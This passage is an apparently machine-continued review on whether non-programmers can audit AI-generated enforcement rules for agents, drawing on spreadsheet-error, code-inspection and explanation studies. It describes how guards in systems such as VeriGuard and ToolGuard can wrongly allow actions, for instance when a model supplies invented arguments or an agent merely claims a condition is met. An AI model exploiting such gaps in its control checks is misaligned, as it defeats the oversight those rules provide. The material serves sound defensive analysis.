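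The evidence on whether spreadsheet experience helps people find errors is mixed. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reports that in the 1993 experiment, MBA students with more than 250 hours of spreadsheet work caught no more errors than students with little or none. But *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 industry professionals with 34 accounting and finance students and found that the professionals corrected significantly more errors of certain types. In a follow-up, *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), the professionals also did better overall and finished sooner.

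The results need not conflict, because professionals differ from students in more than spreadsheet practice. Bishop and McDaid also recorded every cell that participants selected. Those who inspected a larger share of the cells corrected more errors, so some of the skill may be the habit of looking at every cell.

Giving people a list of known error types also has mixed effects. Purser and Chadwick had professionals and students search for errors before and after learning a classification of them. Afterwards, people found more weaknesses that don't yet produce a wrong number, such as a tax rate typed directly into a formula. But Powell and colleagues note in their review that the same people then found fewer of the errors that did produce wrong numbers. An auditor who works from a list of typical defects in enforcement code might likewise find more of the listed defects but fewer of the others.

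### The errors people miss

The average catch rate is 63%, but it varies widely by type of error. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports a rate near 90% only for mechanical slips in short formulas, such as a mistyped number or a reference to the neighbouring cell. The rate is far lower for omissions, slips in long formulas, and logic errors, where the formula does the wrong calculation.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises an experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers inspected a spreadsheet containing 14 errors. Nobody found all 14, and fewer than 60% of the participants caught even the simplest one. For half of the errors the detection rate was below 40%, and for three it was below 10%.

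An earlier experiment shows how an omission arises and why checkers miss it. In *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996), 72 business students built a small spreadsheet to price a garden-sized wall in brick or lava rock. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, at $10 an hour per person plus 20% for benefits. Labour therefore costs $576. Adding $480 for bricks and a 30% profit margin gives a bid of $1,373. Of the students' 30 errors, 17 were omissions. Eleven students forgot that the crew had two people. This mistake halves the labour cost and lowers the brick bid to about $998, which doesn't look wrong unless it is checked against the instructions.

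After 20 minutes of teaching on how to look for errors, 19 of the students with a wrong spreadsheet tried to correct it, and only three succeeded. The students were checking their own work, and people find it particularly hard to recognise their own omissions, so an outside auditor would probably do better. But "crews of two" is a short phrase of the same kind as "their own", which language models drop from policies.

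### Programmers miss a lot as well

Professional programmers do not do much better when they inspect program code, which suggests that these failures do not come mainly from a lack of training. According to Panko's 2016 review, a single inspector catches 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of code. In one of the experiments behind that range, by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. The best team found 63%, according to Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). In industry, teams usually find 60% to 80%.

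The comparison shows that being able to read the notation is not enough to catch errors reliably. Even proofreaders catch only about 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. The business students' results don't make them better inspectors than programmers, because the students had a page of labelled figures, and program code is generally longer and harder to follow.

A good part of the failure therefore comes from ordinary human fallibility, which teaching compliance officers to program would not remove. Lack of training adds to the failure, but the spreadsheet experiments can't show how much because their participants could generally read a formula. Someone who can't follow a Python condition will presumably do worse than 63%, except on errors they can see without following it, such as a wrong baggage allowance.

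### What 63% means for a whole set of rules

An auditor who signs off a set of rules wants to have found every error, or at least every serious one. Suppose the code contains three errors and the auditor has a 63% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all three is

0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25,

or about one in four. With five errors it is about 10%. With eight errors, as many as there were broken airline rules when Yu and colleagues turned off their checks, it is about 2.5%. This fits the two experiments by Galletta's groups, in which no participant found every error.

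There is good evidence that readers do not find errors independently of one another. If three readers each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, all three would miss it about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Groups of three in Panko's 1999 experiment should then have reported about 95% of the errors, but they reported 83%, missing more than three times as many as expected.

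The most likely explanation is that the same errors are hard for everyone. Suppose readers catch half the errors 95% of the time and the other half only 31% of the time. The average is still 63%. Three readers together would find nearly all of the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones, or 84% overall, which is very close to what Panko observed. One reader's chance of finding three errors would be 86% if all three were easy and 3% if all three were hard, and an auditor doesn't know beforehand which kind the code contains.

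Auditors also differ in how many errors they catch, which raises the one-in-four figure. If half of them caught 83% of errors and the other half 43%, the average would still be 63%, but the chance that a randomly chosen auditor finds all three errors would rise to about 33%. Errors can also share a cause. A model that misreads one clause may write the same mistake into several guards, and an auditor will find all of these mistakes or none, depending on whether they recognize the misreading or share it. The one-in-four figure is therefore only a reasonable starting point.

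### What a group adds

Software companies have inspected code in teams since the 1970s, when Fagan developed a procedure for it at IBM. The developer first explains the module to the team. Each inspector then studies it alone before the team meets to go through it. One person runs the meeting, another paraphrases the code aloud and a third records the errors. The meeting is only for finding errors. The developer fixes them later, and somebody checks the fixes.

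Panko's students followed a simplified version. No group found a new error when it met. The members only combined what they had already found separately, and one group lost an error that a member had reported. Most of the gain from working in groups was in the errors that individuals found hardest, where one person in three might have noticed something the others hadn't. A company could probably get much of the benefit by having three people read the rules separately and merging their lists. The explanation at the start is harder to do without. Panko's 2016 review cites an experiment by Joseph that confirmed its importance, especially for complicated logic.

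Reviewers can also use separate lists to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one reader finds ten errors and a second finds eight, and five are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, or about 16 in total. The two lists contain 13 different errors, so about three have not been found. If both readers tend to miss the same hard errors, the true number will be higher. Three people with the same background probably miss some of the same errors, which is a reason to choose reviewers from different professions.

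### Reading too fast and feeling sure

Students' feeling of having finished was a poor guide to when to stop inspecting. Panko's 2006 paper reports on another group, who were exempt from the 45-minute rule and could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors, compared with 63% for the students who followed the rule.

Records from software companies also suggest that slower inspectors find more errors. In one set, inspectors who read 150 lines an hour found errors in 3.7% of the lines, and those who read 750 lines an hour found errors in 0.8%. Haste may not explain the whole difference, because nobody knew how many errors the code contained, and inspectors may have read some code faster because it was simple and had fewer errors. The usual advice, according to Panko's 2016 review, is to read about 100 lines an hour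 for no more than an hour at a time.

At that pace, the 1,283 lines of rules that an agent produced in 34 minutes for *ActPlane* would take each inspector about 13 hours, spread over 13 sessions. Panko suggests that companies may need to spend 20% to 40% of their development effort on testing spreadsheets, but such percentages are a poor guide when development takes half an hour, so a company budgeting for an audit should start from the amount of code to be read.

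People are also far too confident, whether they are building a spreadsheet or checking one. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, the typical student developer estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were among the successful 14%, well over half raised their hands. Panko's 1999 inspectors, who were checking spreadsheets, were also overconfident when they worked alone.

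Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch and have no experience of the ones they miss. An auditor who finds six errors in a set of rules will naturally feel the inspection went well, but at a catch rate of 63%, three or four more would probably remain. An approval is therefore worth little more when the auditor is confident in it.

### How trained auditors checked working spreadsheets

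Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, developed a procedure for auditing spreadsheets that companies were already using. Their auditors were students or recent graduates in business or engineering, and none was a professional programmer. They had several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training in the procedure.

The procedure has eleven steps. The auditor runs two commercial checking programs and records their results, then writes down what each sheet is for and which functions it uses. Next, the auditor works through the programs' warnings and a set of maps. Each map replaces every cell with a code showing whether it contains a label, a number or a formula, and whether the formula is a copy of its neighbour, so cells that break the pattern stand out. The auditor reads all the formulas not yet reviewed only after these checks.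 Finally, the auditor changes some inputs and watches the results, rates the design, and records the time taken.

The auditors found 483 errors in 50 spreadsheets, counting a mistake copied across several cells as one. Only three spreadsheets had no errors. The table shows how the auditors found each type of error.

| Type of error | Found | From the maps | From automatic tests | By reading the remaining formulas |
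|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number typed into a formula | 182 | 93 | 62 | 27 |
| Reference to the wrong cell | 159 | 40 | 91 | 28 |
| Wrong logic | 106 | 59 | 24 | 23 |
| Faulty copying | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Omission | 13 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong input data | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Reading scores poorly in the table partly because it came last, after the easier errors had been found. The table can't give a catch rate because nobody knew how many errors the spreadsheets contained. The automatic tests found no omissions, and the auditors found only 13. Omissions may be rare, but the more probable reason is that the auditors had no access to the developers and could seldom know what should have been there.

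In tests of one of the programs, about 90% of the warnings were false alarms, and 64% of the cells with errors got no warning. Aurigemma and Panko got even worse results when they tried two such programs on errors people had made naturally. Software does better on enforcement code when a rule doesn't fit the agent's tools, but it misses omissions there too.

An audit took 3.25 hours on average, and the longest took over 15 hours. The maps may be the idea most worth borrowing. A similar map of enforcement code would be a grid of the policy's clauses and the agent's tools, where a guard that lacked the confirmation requirement would appear as an empty cell. No one has tested whether this would help compliance officers as much as the spreadsheet maps helped these auditors.

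### The case for inspection under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made inspection a legal matter for American companies by requiring them to assess their controls over financial reporting. A company may not call its controls effective if they have any material weakness, then defined as more than a remote chance that a significant misstatement would go unnoticed. Most companies used spreadsheets for their reporting, and few tested them thoroughly.

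Panko argued in 2006 that such companies could hardly claim to comply. He cited the accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand, which found that 91% of the spreadsheets it checked had an error of at least 5% in a final result. Powell and colleagues are rightly wary of such statistics, because the firms seldom explained how they chose the spreadsheets or what they counted as an error. But they report that no study of actual spreadsheets has found errors to be rare.

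Panko recommended that teams inspect every formula. He criticized a widely used guide from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which listed inspection tenth among twelve controls and assigned it to one person. He also distinguished inspection from an accountant's audit, in which the auditor samples items to judge whether the process is under control. Sampling a tenth of an agent's rules could show that the generator is unreliable, but it would miss most of the individual errors.

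Panko's preference for reading over testing applies less well to enforcement code. He thought that business people would need weeks of training to choose good test cases, and that for most spreadsheets nobody knows the right answer to compare the result with. Choosing test cases is just as hard for enforcement code. But a compliance officer can often say whether the airline should let a particular customer cancel, so not knowing the right answer is much less of a problem.

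### When AI writes the formulas

Language models now write both spreadsheet formulas and guards, so recent studies of people checking formulas are especially relevant. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), which examines a collection of spreadsheet disasters, argues that AI lets people produce more formulas while understanding fewer of them. A person checking a formula that AI wrote is in much the same position as the compliance officer, because neither wrote what they are checking.

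In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), an AI assistant for building spreadsheets, participants did very little testing or correcting with either TableTalk or the comparison tool. Evaluators later found formula errors in the output of both. One participant noticed a problem but never looked at the formula, and instead kept telling the assistant that a score below 100 should not display "excellent". A compliance officer might well do the same with a faulty rule. This approach is reasonable, but it only works for errors that have already appeared in a result.

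Better explanations seem to help a little. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, a tool that explains an AI agent's work inside the spreadsheet and lets the user explore alternatives. Its 16 participants noticed 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 with an ordinary assistant, and succeeded at 53% of the tasks with Pista and 50% without it. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. Participants still rated Pista as significantly more helpful and described growing trust in it, which is a little worrying given how similar the success rates were.

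A company could also have a second model do the inspection. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12, and the weakest found two. Several models overlooked omissions, such as a profit formula that left out the fixed costs. Newer models have since replaced all 20, so the scores mainly show that by 2025 the best models could match or beat a typical human reader on a small spreadsheet.

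## Reading generated code, or a plain-language explanation of it

A compliance officer who receives a set of generated rules can try to read the code or ask for a description of it in plain English. A description is easier to follow, but it can differ from the code without anyone noticing. In the best evidence on descriptions, marketing and sales staff often missed serious flaws even though the descriptions were accurate.

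### How readable the code is

By one automatic measure, models now write code about as readable as code written by people. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared human-written Python functions for 2,735 programming tasks with versions by GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and two other models. About a third of the tasks came from open-source projects and the rest from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. A scoring model rated each function on features such as wording, structure and layout.

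The overall scores were similar, but the generated code had its own typical faults, including needless complexity, redundant comments and calls to unknown library functions. Prompts that specified a function's name and inputs, set constraints or described a style tended to produce more readable code, though the effect was limited. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) also reports that generated code had fewer bugs than human code but occasionally had serious structural problems on the hardest tasks.

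These scores concern readability for programmers, and a good score doesn't prove that any particular reader understands the code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), researchers usually test understanding by asking people to describe what a program does, give an opinion such as a better name for a function, rate their own confidence, or change or repair the code. An auditor's own confidence rating is probably the least useful of these, given how overconfident the spreadsheet inspectors were.

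Even programmers can work with generated code without understanding it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 computer science graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program, with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. They did significantly better at the tasks with Copilot but understood the program no better. Students who kept going back to look at the code after writing some understood more.

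Programmers have also complained about the quality of generated code. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025), 16 students and developers each used one of two assistants to create or edit whole programs, and rated the results 2.8 out of 5 on average. Most complaints were about what the programs failed to do, but some participants said the code lacked clarity or comments. One of the assistants ran on GPT-3.5, so the ratings are a poor guide to current models.

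Comments seem likely to help non-programmers because they are in English. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested the effect of comments on 173 programmers, who first tried to solve a JavaScript problem alone and then received an AI-generated solution with or without comments. Those who saw comments adopted more of the generated code, regardless of their expertise. The experiment measured adoption by comparing each participant's final code with the AI's, so it doesn't show whether comments helped anyone find errors. The paper also reviews earlier experiments. In one, comments on individual functions helped people understand Java programs. In another, even poor comments made code seem more readable.

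This is a problem for an audit because the same model usually writes the code, the comments and the names. Suppose the faulty airline rule, which checks only whether a customer has insurance, had the comment "the insurance must cover the reason for cancelling". The comment would reassure a compliance officer, but the computer would ignore it. Names can mislead in the same way, as `action_requested_by_user` did when it checked for any request at all. An auditor who relies on the English parts of the code learns mainly what the code was meant to do.

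For people who can't program, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, analysed 18 public accounts of building software with AI. One user, who had no programming experience, rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the generated code well enough to see what had broken. Another kept word-for-word records of prompts across four tools but understood very little of the generated code. The accounts are self-reported, and most of the users were trying to build something rather than audit it. There seems to be no controlled experiment on how many errors non-programmers find in generated code.

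### What a page of enforcement code leaves out

Even a programmer can't always tell from a rule's text what verdict it will give. Suppose a model corrects the airline rule by adding a function that checks whether the insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling (an illustration):

```python
def check_insurance(booking, conversation):
    reason = ask_model("Why is the customer cancelling?", conversation)
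    covered = booking.insurance.get(reason, True)
    if is_economy(booking) and not covered:
        raise PolicyViolation("insurance does not cover this reason")
```

This looks like a good version of the clause, but much of its behaviour depends on things outside these lines. `is_economy` is a helper function defined elsewhere in the program. If it recognises "economy" but not "basic_economy", the rule will never apply to the cheapest tickets.

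The expression `get(reason, True)` looks up the reason in the customer's insurance record and uses `True` if the record has no entry for it. A customer with an empty record therefore counts as fully covered. Changing `True` to `False` would make the code block this case instead of wrongly allowing it, but a reader who doesn't program is unlikely to know that `True` is a default.

The order of the checks matters too. Customers without insurance may still cancel within 24 hours of booking, so the guard has to test for that exception first and skip `check_insurance` when it applies. A reader can't tell from this function alone whether the guard does so.

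Finally, `ask_model` has a language model read the conversation and supply the reason. If the customer writes that her mother is ill, the model might return "family emergency" when the record lists "illness". The lookup would find no match, and the default would apply even if her insurance covers illness.

Values that a model extracts while the agent is running deserve particular attention, because they make a supposedly deterministic check depend on the model's judgement. In *VeriGuard*, for example, a program verifier checks the policy functions mathematically, but a language model fills in their arguments from the agent's inputs, outputs and other available text.

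A sample in VeriGuard's own prompt shows how the function can receive wrong arguments. The sample request is to email Alex, whose address is given, and Dona, who is identified only by name. The sample answer still lists an address for Dona, at the same domain as Alex's. If that domain is the company's and the policy forbids emails to outside addresses, the function would approve Dona's invented address even if the agent was about to write to her private one. The mathematical proof would still be valid, because it covers only what the function does with the arguments it receives.

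Such errors may be rare. VeriGuard made every decision correctly on a benchmark of access to hospital databases, and no attack succeeded against it in its main tests on a benchmark of attacks on agents. But an auditor would not find these errors by reading the policy function. When no user is available to clarify an ambiguous request, VeriGuard also generates code based on the interpretation that seems most plausible, and an auditor should ask to see such assumptions.

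*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar division of labour. Ordinary code reads a tool call's name and arguments directly, and a language model extracts other facts from the agent's reasoning. The researchers state that their guarantee excludes extraction errors, and they suggest that a human administrator could review the extraction prompt as well as the rules. If a rule lacks an input, it returns "unknown", which doesn't count as a violation because they define a violation as a rule returning "false".

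NOMOS avoids some of this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues designed it to take facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, and to reach a verdict without calling a language model. The agent therefore can't satisfy a rule merely by claiming to have met its condition, but an auditor still has to know how the software establishes each fact.

Rules can also depend on how a system names its data. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant that must close any window more than 20% open when it switches on the air conditioning. The compiled rule specifies the tool that reads the windows' positions, a pattern for recognising the right data fields, and the threshold of 20. With the windows 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule correctly requires the assistant to close the first two. If one window's field name didn't fit the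 pattern, the assistant could leave that window open, and a person reading the rule would see nothing wrong with it.

That system also uses a language model to compile the policy at the start of each conversation, so an auditor could approve the policy, the compiler or a sample of its output, but not the exact rules that will govern the next conversation.

### Who has tested whether the rules are readable

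Developers of enforcement systems often call their rules interpretable or auditable, but they seem not to have tested this with the people who would audit them. Bhat and colleagues measured task completion and policy compliance on eight benchmarks. The ToolGuard and AgentSpec evaluations also measured performance.

*ToolGuardian* recommends that a policy remain "explicit, testable, and independently auditable". It proposes further checks, including tests that cover every rule, tests with deliberately altered rules, and scenarios written by independent people. These could expose wrong rules, but none would measure whether a manager can read a rule. Datla and colleagues designed a compact rule language partly for auditability. They compared the generated rules with human versions, which tests accuracy but not readability, and they call for future work on user feedback.

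Readability isn't always a design goal either. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lists four ways its Datalog rules differ from earlier systems: they can express more kinds of policy, track dependencies between events, cover several agents at once and give deterministic verdicts. Readability isn't on the list, and a language that can express more may well be harder for a compliance officer to read.

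Tests may be lacking partly because developers expect other developers to write and read the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 13 academic proposals with 14 policy layers in products. End users' policies generally stay in ordinary language and rely on the model to obey them, while software deterministically enforces developers' policies. People who don't program therefore tend to get policies that they can read but that constrain the agent least.

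*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a tool for working out a company's access rules from records of who has used which files or systems. An algorithm finds the rules, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then summarises them for readers such as managers and university deans.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether these summaries were comprehensible, but they report no test with human readers. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare each summary with the formal rules. Average scores ranged from 90.0% to 99.8% across five rule sets, which had 3 to 29 rules each. If the second model judged correctly, these scores are useful evidence that the summaries are accurate, but they don't show that a dean would understand them.

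The averages also make the errors look smaller than they are. In the set of three rules, two scored 100% and the average was 90%, so the third must have scored about 70%. The summary had wrongly merged two overlapping rules. Across all five sets, 69 of the 79 rules received full marks. An auditor needs to know which ten did not, because the wrong parts of a summary may read as smoothly as the rest.

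### What business staff found in accurate explanations

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, came much closer to testing what a compliance officer would have to do. They gave marketing and sales professionals English explanations of data analyses that a model had carried out in code. Without seeing the code, the participants had to list any errors or omissions in the analysis.

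The first survey had 10 participants. All had a university degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had professional experience in programming or data science. Each assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. In one, the AI chose a model to predict sales, and in another it explained why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates.

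Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results. Virk and Liu reviewed every explanation by hand and corrected any that did not describe the code faithfully, completely and in accessible language. To make participants suspicious, they included a highlighted note with every task warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

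The participants had explanations that researchers had corrected by hand, which few auditors will get. Even so, they found none of the flaws consistently. Only one person noticed many of them, and some of the flaws that nobody noticed could have led to bad business decisions. The table gives four examples.

| The AI's task | What was wrong | Knowledge needed | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
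| Add variables that help predict sales | Useful variables were missing | Marketing and data science | None |
| Find the spending and other settings that maximise sales | It never considered going beyond past levels | General reasoning | None |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | Marketing | A minority |
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | Data science or general reasoning | 5 of 10 |

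Virk and Liu classified the flaws by content, and a flaw could belong to more than one class. Of the flaws participants reported, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required neither kind of expertise to spot. The technical share may be high because the analyses contained many technical flaws, so these figures don't measure the share of each kind of flaw that participants caught. Still, they show that people without technical training can sometimes make valid criticisms of technical work. Participants also made invalid criticisms, and one thought that more data should go into testing a model than into training it.

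The missed holidays are the most worrying result for an audit. Marketers know that holidays affect sales, yet most participants did not apply that knowledge when reading about an unfamiliar method. Virk and Liu conclude that the main difficulty was using domain knowledge in a technical context, since the warnings and bonuses make overconfidence an unlikely explanation. A compliance officer who knows the refund policy might similarly read a description of the refund rules without asking what happens to gift cards.

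Participants were also better at noticing explicit errors than missing elements, as people were with spreadsheets. An accurate explanation describes what the code does, so if the code lacks a rule, the explanation leaves it out too, and readers have to notice that it is missing.

Virk and Liu then tried to improve the format. They recruited 18 new participants with the same kind of background and gave them new AI answers to the same eight tasks. Each person saw four explanations set out as separate steps, and four that also offered two alternatives for each of the AI's decisions. Of the 9 people who saw only the steps, 8 noticed when the AI tested only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey and 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives.

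Breaking an explanation into steps takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but the evidence for it is weak. If the alternatives made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 would still occur by chance about 13% of the time. The price flaw was also the only one that the steps made much easier to find. On four other tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives, even though the alternatives had no direct connection with those flaws. Perhaps considering other options made participants think harder. Some found the alternatives too technical, and others wanted to see forecasts or charts instead of descriptions of methods. Tools that show intermediate values might help with the latter.

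A compliance officer might do better than these participants, because most enforcement rules are simpler than statistical models and the officer can compare the explanation with a written policy. But the researchers made the explanations in this study as faithful as they could, and a company that generates explanations automatically can't assume that its own are as faithful.

### When a clear explanation is wrong

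An explanation is faithful if it describes what the code actually does. A reader can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is clear, but can judge whether it is faithful only by comparing it with the code or its behaviour. The airline rule that checks only for insurance shows the difference. A model might explain it in either of these ways:

- Outside the usual exceptions, economy customers can cancel only if they have travel insurance.
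- Outside the usual exceptions, economy customers can cancel only if their travel insurance covers the reason.

Both sentences are clear. The first accurately describes the faulty code, so a compliance officer who compared it with the policy would have a good chance of noticing the missing condition. The second matches the policy instead of the code, so the officer would see no discrepancy and would approve the faulty code.

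A model that has read the policy could easily write the second sentence, because the policy states what the rule should do and the code nearly does it. The risk is greater when the English isn't based on the code. In *ShieldAgent* (2025), GPT-4o turns each policy into a set of rules. It writes both an English description of each rule and a formula in temporal logic (a notation for the order in which things must happen) from the policy. Comparing the description with the policy can show whether the model interpreted the clause correctly, but not whether the formula is right.

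A model that misreads a clause when it writes code can repeat the mistake when it explains the code, just as it can in tests it writes. Another model might catch the mistake, but two models can misread a clause the same way.

The explaining model's input probably matters as much as the choice of model. If the model is given the code without the policy or the comments, it is less likely to repeat the policy's wording. Someone can then compare its explanation with the policy as a separate step. The automatic check by Habib and colleagues, which restated access rules in English, also kept the comparison separate.

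A wrong explanation can do more harm than none. Virk and Liu cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations led people to rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were incorrect.

### Translating code back into English by fixed rules

A conventional program can explain generated code in English without a language model. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) describe a spreadsheet assistant they built that includes such a program. The user asks for a calculation in ordinary language, and OpenAI's Codex writes Python code, which the user never sees. The program then analyses the code and describes it as a series of steps, using a set phrase for each operation. Liu and colleagues call this "grounded abstraction matching" because the user sees how the system expresses a request and can edit the steps to correct it.

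In their example, a journalist wants the average length of each astronaut's missions. The code divides the astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions, and the translation includes this detail. STS was the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so a reader who knows that some astronauts flew on other spacecraft can see the error without knowing any Python. A language model asked for a friendly summary might well have written "divides the hours by the number of missions", which would have hidden the error.

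Liu and colleagues compared this assistant with one that gave advice on wording requests but did not translate the code. All 24 participants completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The translations did change how people dealt with mistakes. Participants who had them were better at recognising a partly correct answer, and they moved on to the next step of a task 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. One participant immediately saw that the assistant had looked for New Orleans among the Super Bowl's host cities instead of its winning teams.

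This supports using translations, but it doesn't show that non-programmers can audit code with them. Fourteen of the 24 participants were moderately or highly experienced programmers, and only three had little or no experience. Participants could see the results of each calculation in the spreadsheet as well as the translation. The translator covered only part of Python and one of its data libraries, and it failed to explain the code for 13 of 159 requests.

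Liu and colleagues also tested whether the translations kept the important details. They fed each translation back to Codex, and the new code produced the same output as the old about 85% of the time. Codex may have caused some of the failures itself, so the figure is not a direct measure of faithfulness.

This method could suit enforcement code better than general Python because enforcement rules can use a small, fixed set of conditions, as they do in NOMOS. A template could turn the basic economy rule into "Block changes to flights while the cabin is basic economy". Someone who handles bookings might then ask whether a change of cabin counts as a change to the flight. But a template would also turn `action_requested_by_user` into "the user requested this action", repeating the misleading name. To be of much use, the template would have to translate the helper functions and defaults too.

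### Understanding a rule without noticing its mistakes

Even a person who can see and understand a rule may not notice when it gives a bad result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. Some versions of the model used two facts about each apartment and others used eight, but all participants saw the same prediction for a given apartment.

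In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula best predicted the model's prices, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave the same result.

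The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

These were members of the public judging prices, and a formula with numbers is different from a rule that allows or blocks a tool call. They were also judging the model's results, not looking for errors in the formula. But the experiments show that predicting a system's output and noticing when it is wrong are separate skills, and a presentation that helps with one can hinder the other. A company shouldn't assume that a compliance officer who can correctly explain what rules do can also find the faulty ones.

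An audit could borrow the two measures that removed the difference. The compliance officer could write down which verdict the policy requires for a given customer before looking at a rule. Whoever prepares the cases could also point out unusual ones, such as a customer whose insurance doesn't cover her reason for cancelling. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's inner workings until the user asks for them, but did not test this.

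## Checking if-then rules and low-code flows

A company could avoid the risk of unfaithful explanations by writing its rules in a notation that compliance officers can read for themselves. The best-studied candidate is the trigger-action rule, which has the form "if this happens, while these conditions hold, then do that". Millions of people use such rules to control household devices and connect online services, and AgentSpec's rules for agents have the same form. Experiments with household rules suggest that most people can read a single rule, but many can't work out when it will act or what it will do in combination with others.

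### When a rule acts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, distinguish three parts of a rule. The trigger is an event, meaning a change that happens at one moment, such as the temperature falling below 75°F. A condition is a state, which lasts for a while, such as the temperature being below 75°F. The action is what the software then does. The software checks the conditions only when the trigger occurs. For example (an illustration):

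```
WHEN it starts to rain
WHILE the window is open
THEN close the window
```

Anyone can read this rule, but it's easy to miss that it won't always keep the rain out. If somebody opens the window ten minutes into a shower, the rain has already started, so the trigger doesn't occur again and the window stays open. The home needs a second rule that triggers when the window opens.

If-then rules often lack triggers they need. Nandi and Ernst (2016), in *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, analysed 96 rules that people had written for the home-automation platform openHAB and found that 80% had too few triggers. A program decided which triggers each rule needed, so some of the gaps may never have bothered the owners. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, describe openHAB as a system for technically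 skilled users, so inexperience is not a good explanation for the gaps.

The same kind of gap can open between an approval and a payment. Suppose a policy lets an agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, and only after a manager approves the invoice. A model might write:

```
WHEN a manager approves an invoice
WHILE the supplier is on the approved list
THEN allow the payment
```

On Monday the supplier is on the list and the manager approves the invoice. On Wednesday the company removes the supplier because of a fraud warning. On Friday the agent pays the invoice, and nothing stops it because the software checked the list only on Monday. This is a false allow, yet the rule mentions the manager, the approval and the list, so a compliance officer who ticked off the policy's requirements would find nothing missing. A safer rule has the payment itself as its trigger:

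```
WHEN the agent tries to make a payment
WHILE the supplier is not on the approved list
THEN block the payment
```

The company would need a similar rule for payments without an approval.

ToolGuard's guards run at every tool call, so they avoid this version of the error. But a guard can still treat a past event as a lasting state. In the Python airline example, `customer_confirmed` records that the customer once said yes. If she agreed to cancel one booking and the agent then tries to cancel another, `customer_confirmed` may still be true.

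### Whether better wording helps

Ordinary English makes events and states easy to confuse. "If it rains" can refer to the moment when rain starts or to the whole time it is raining. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports two user studies in which people interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given purpose.

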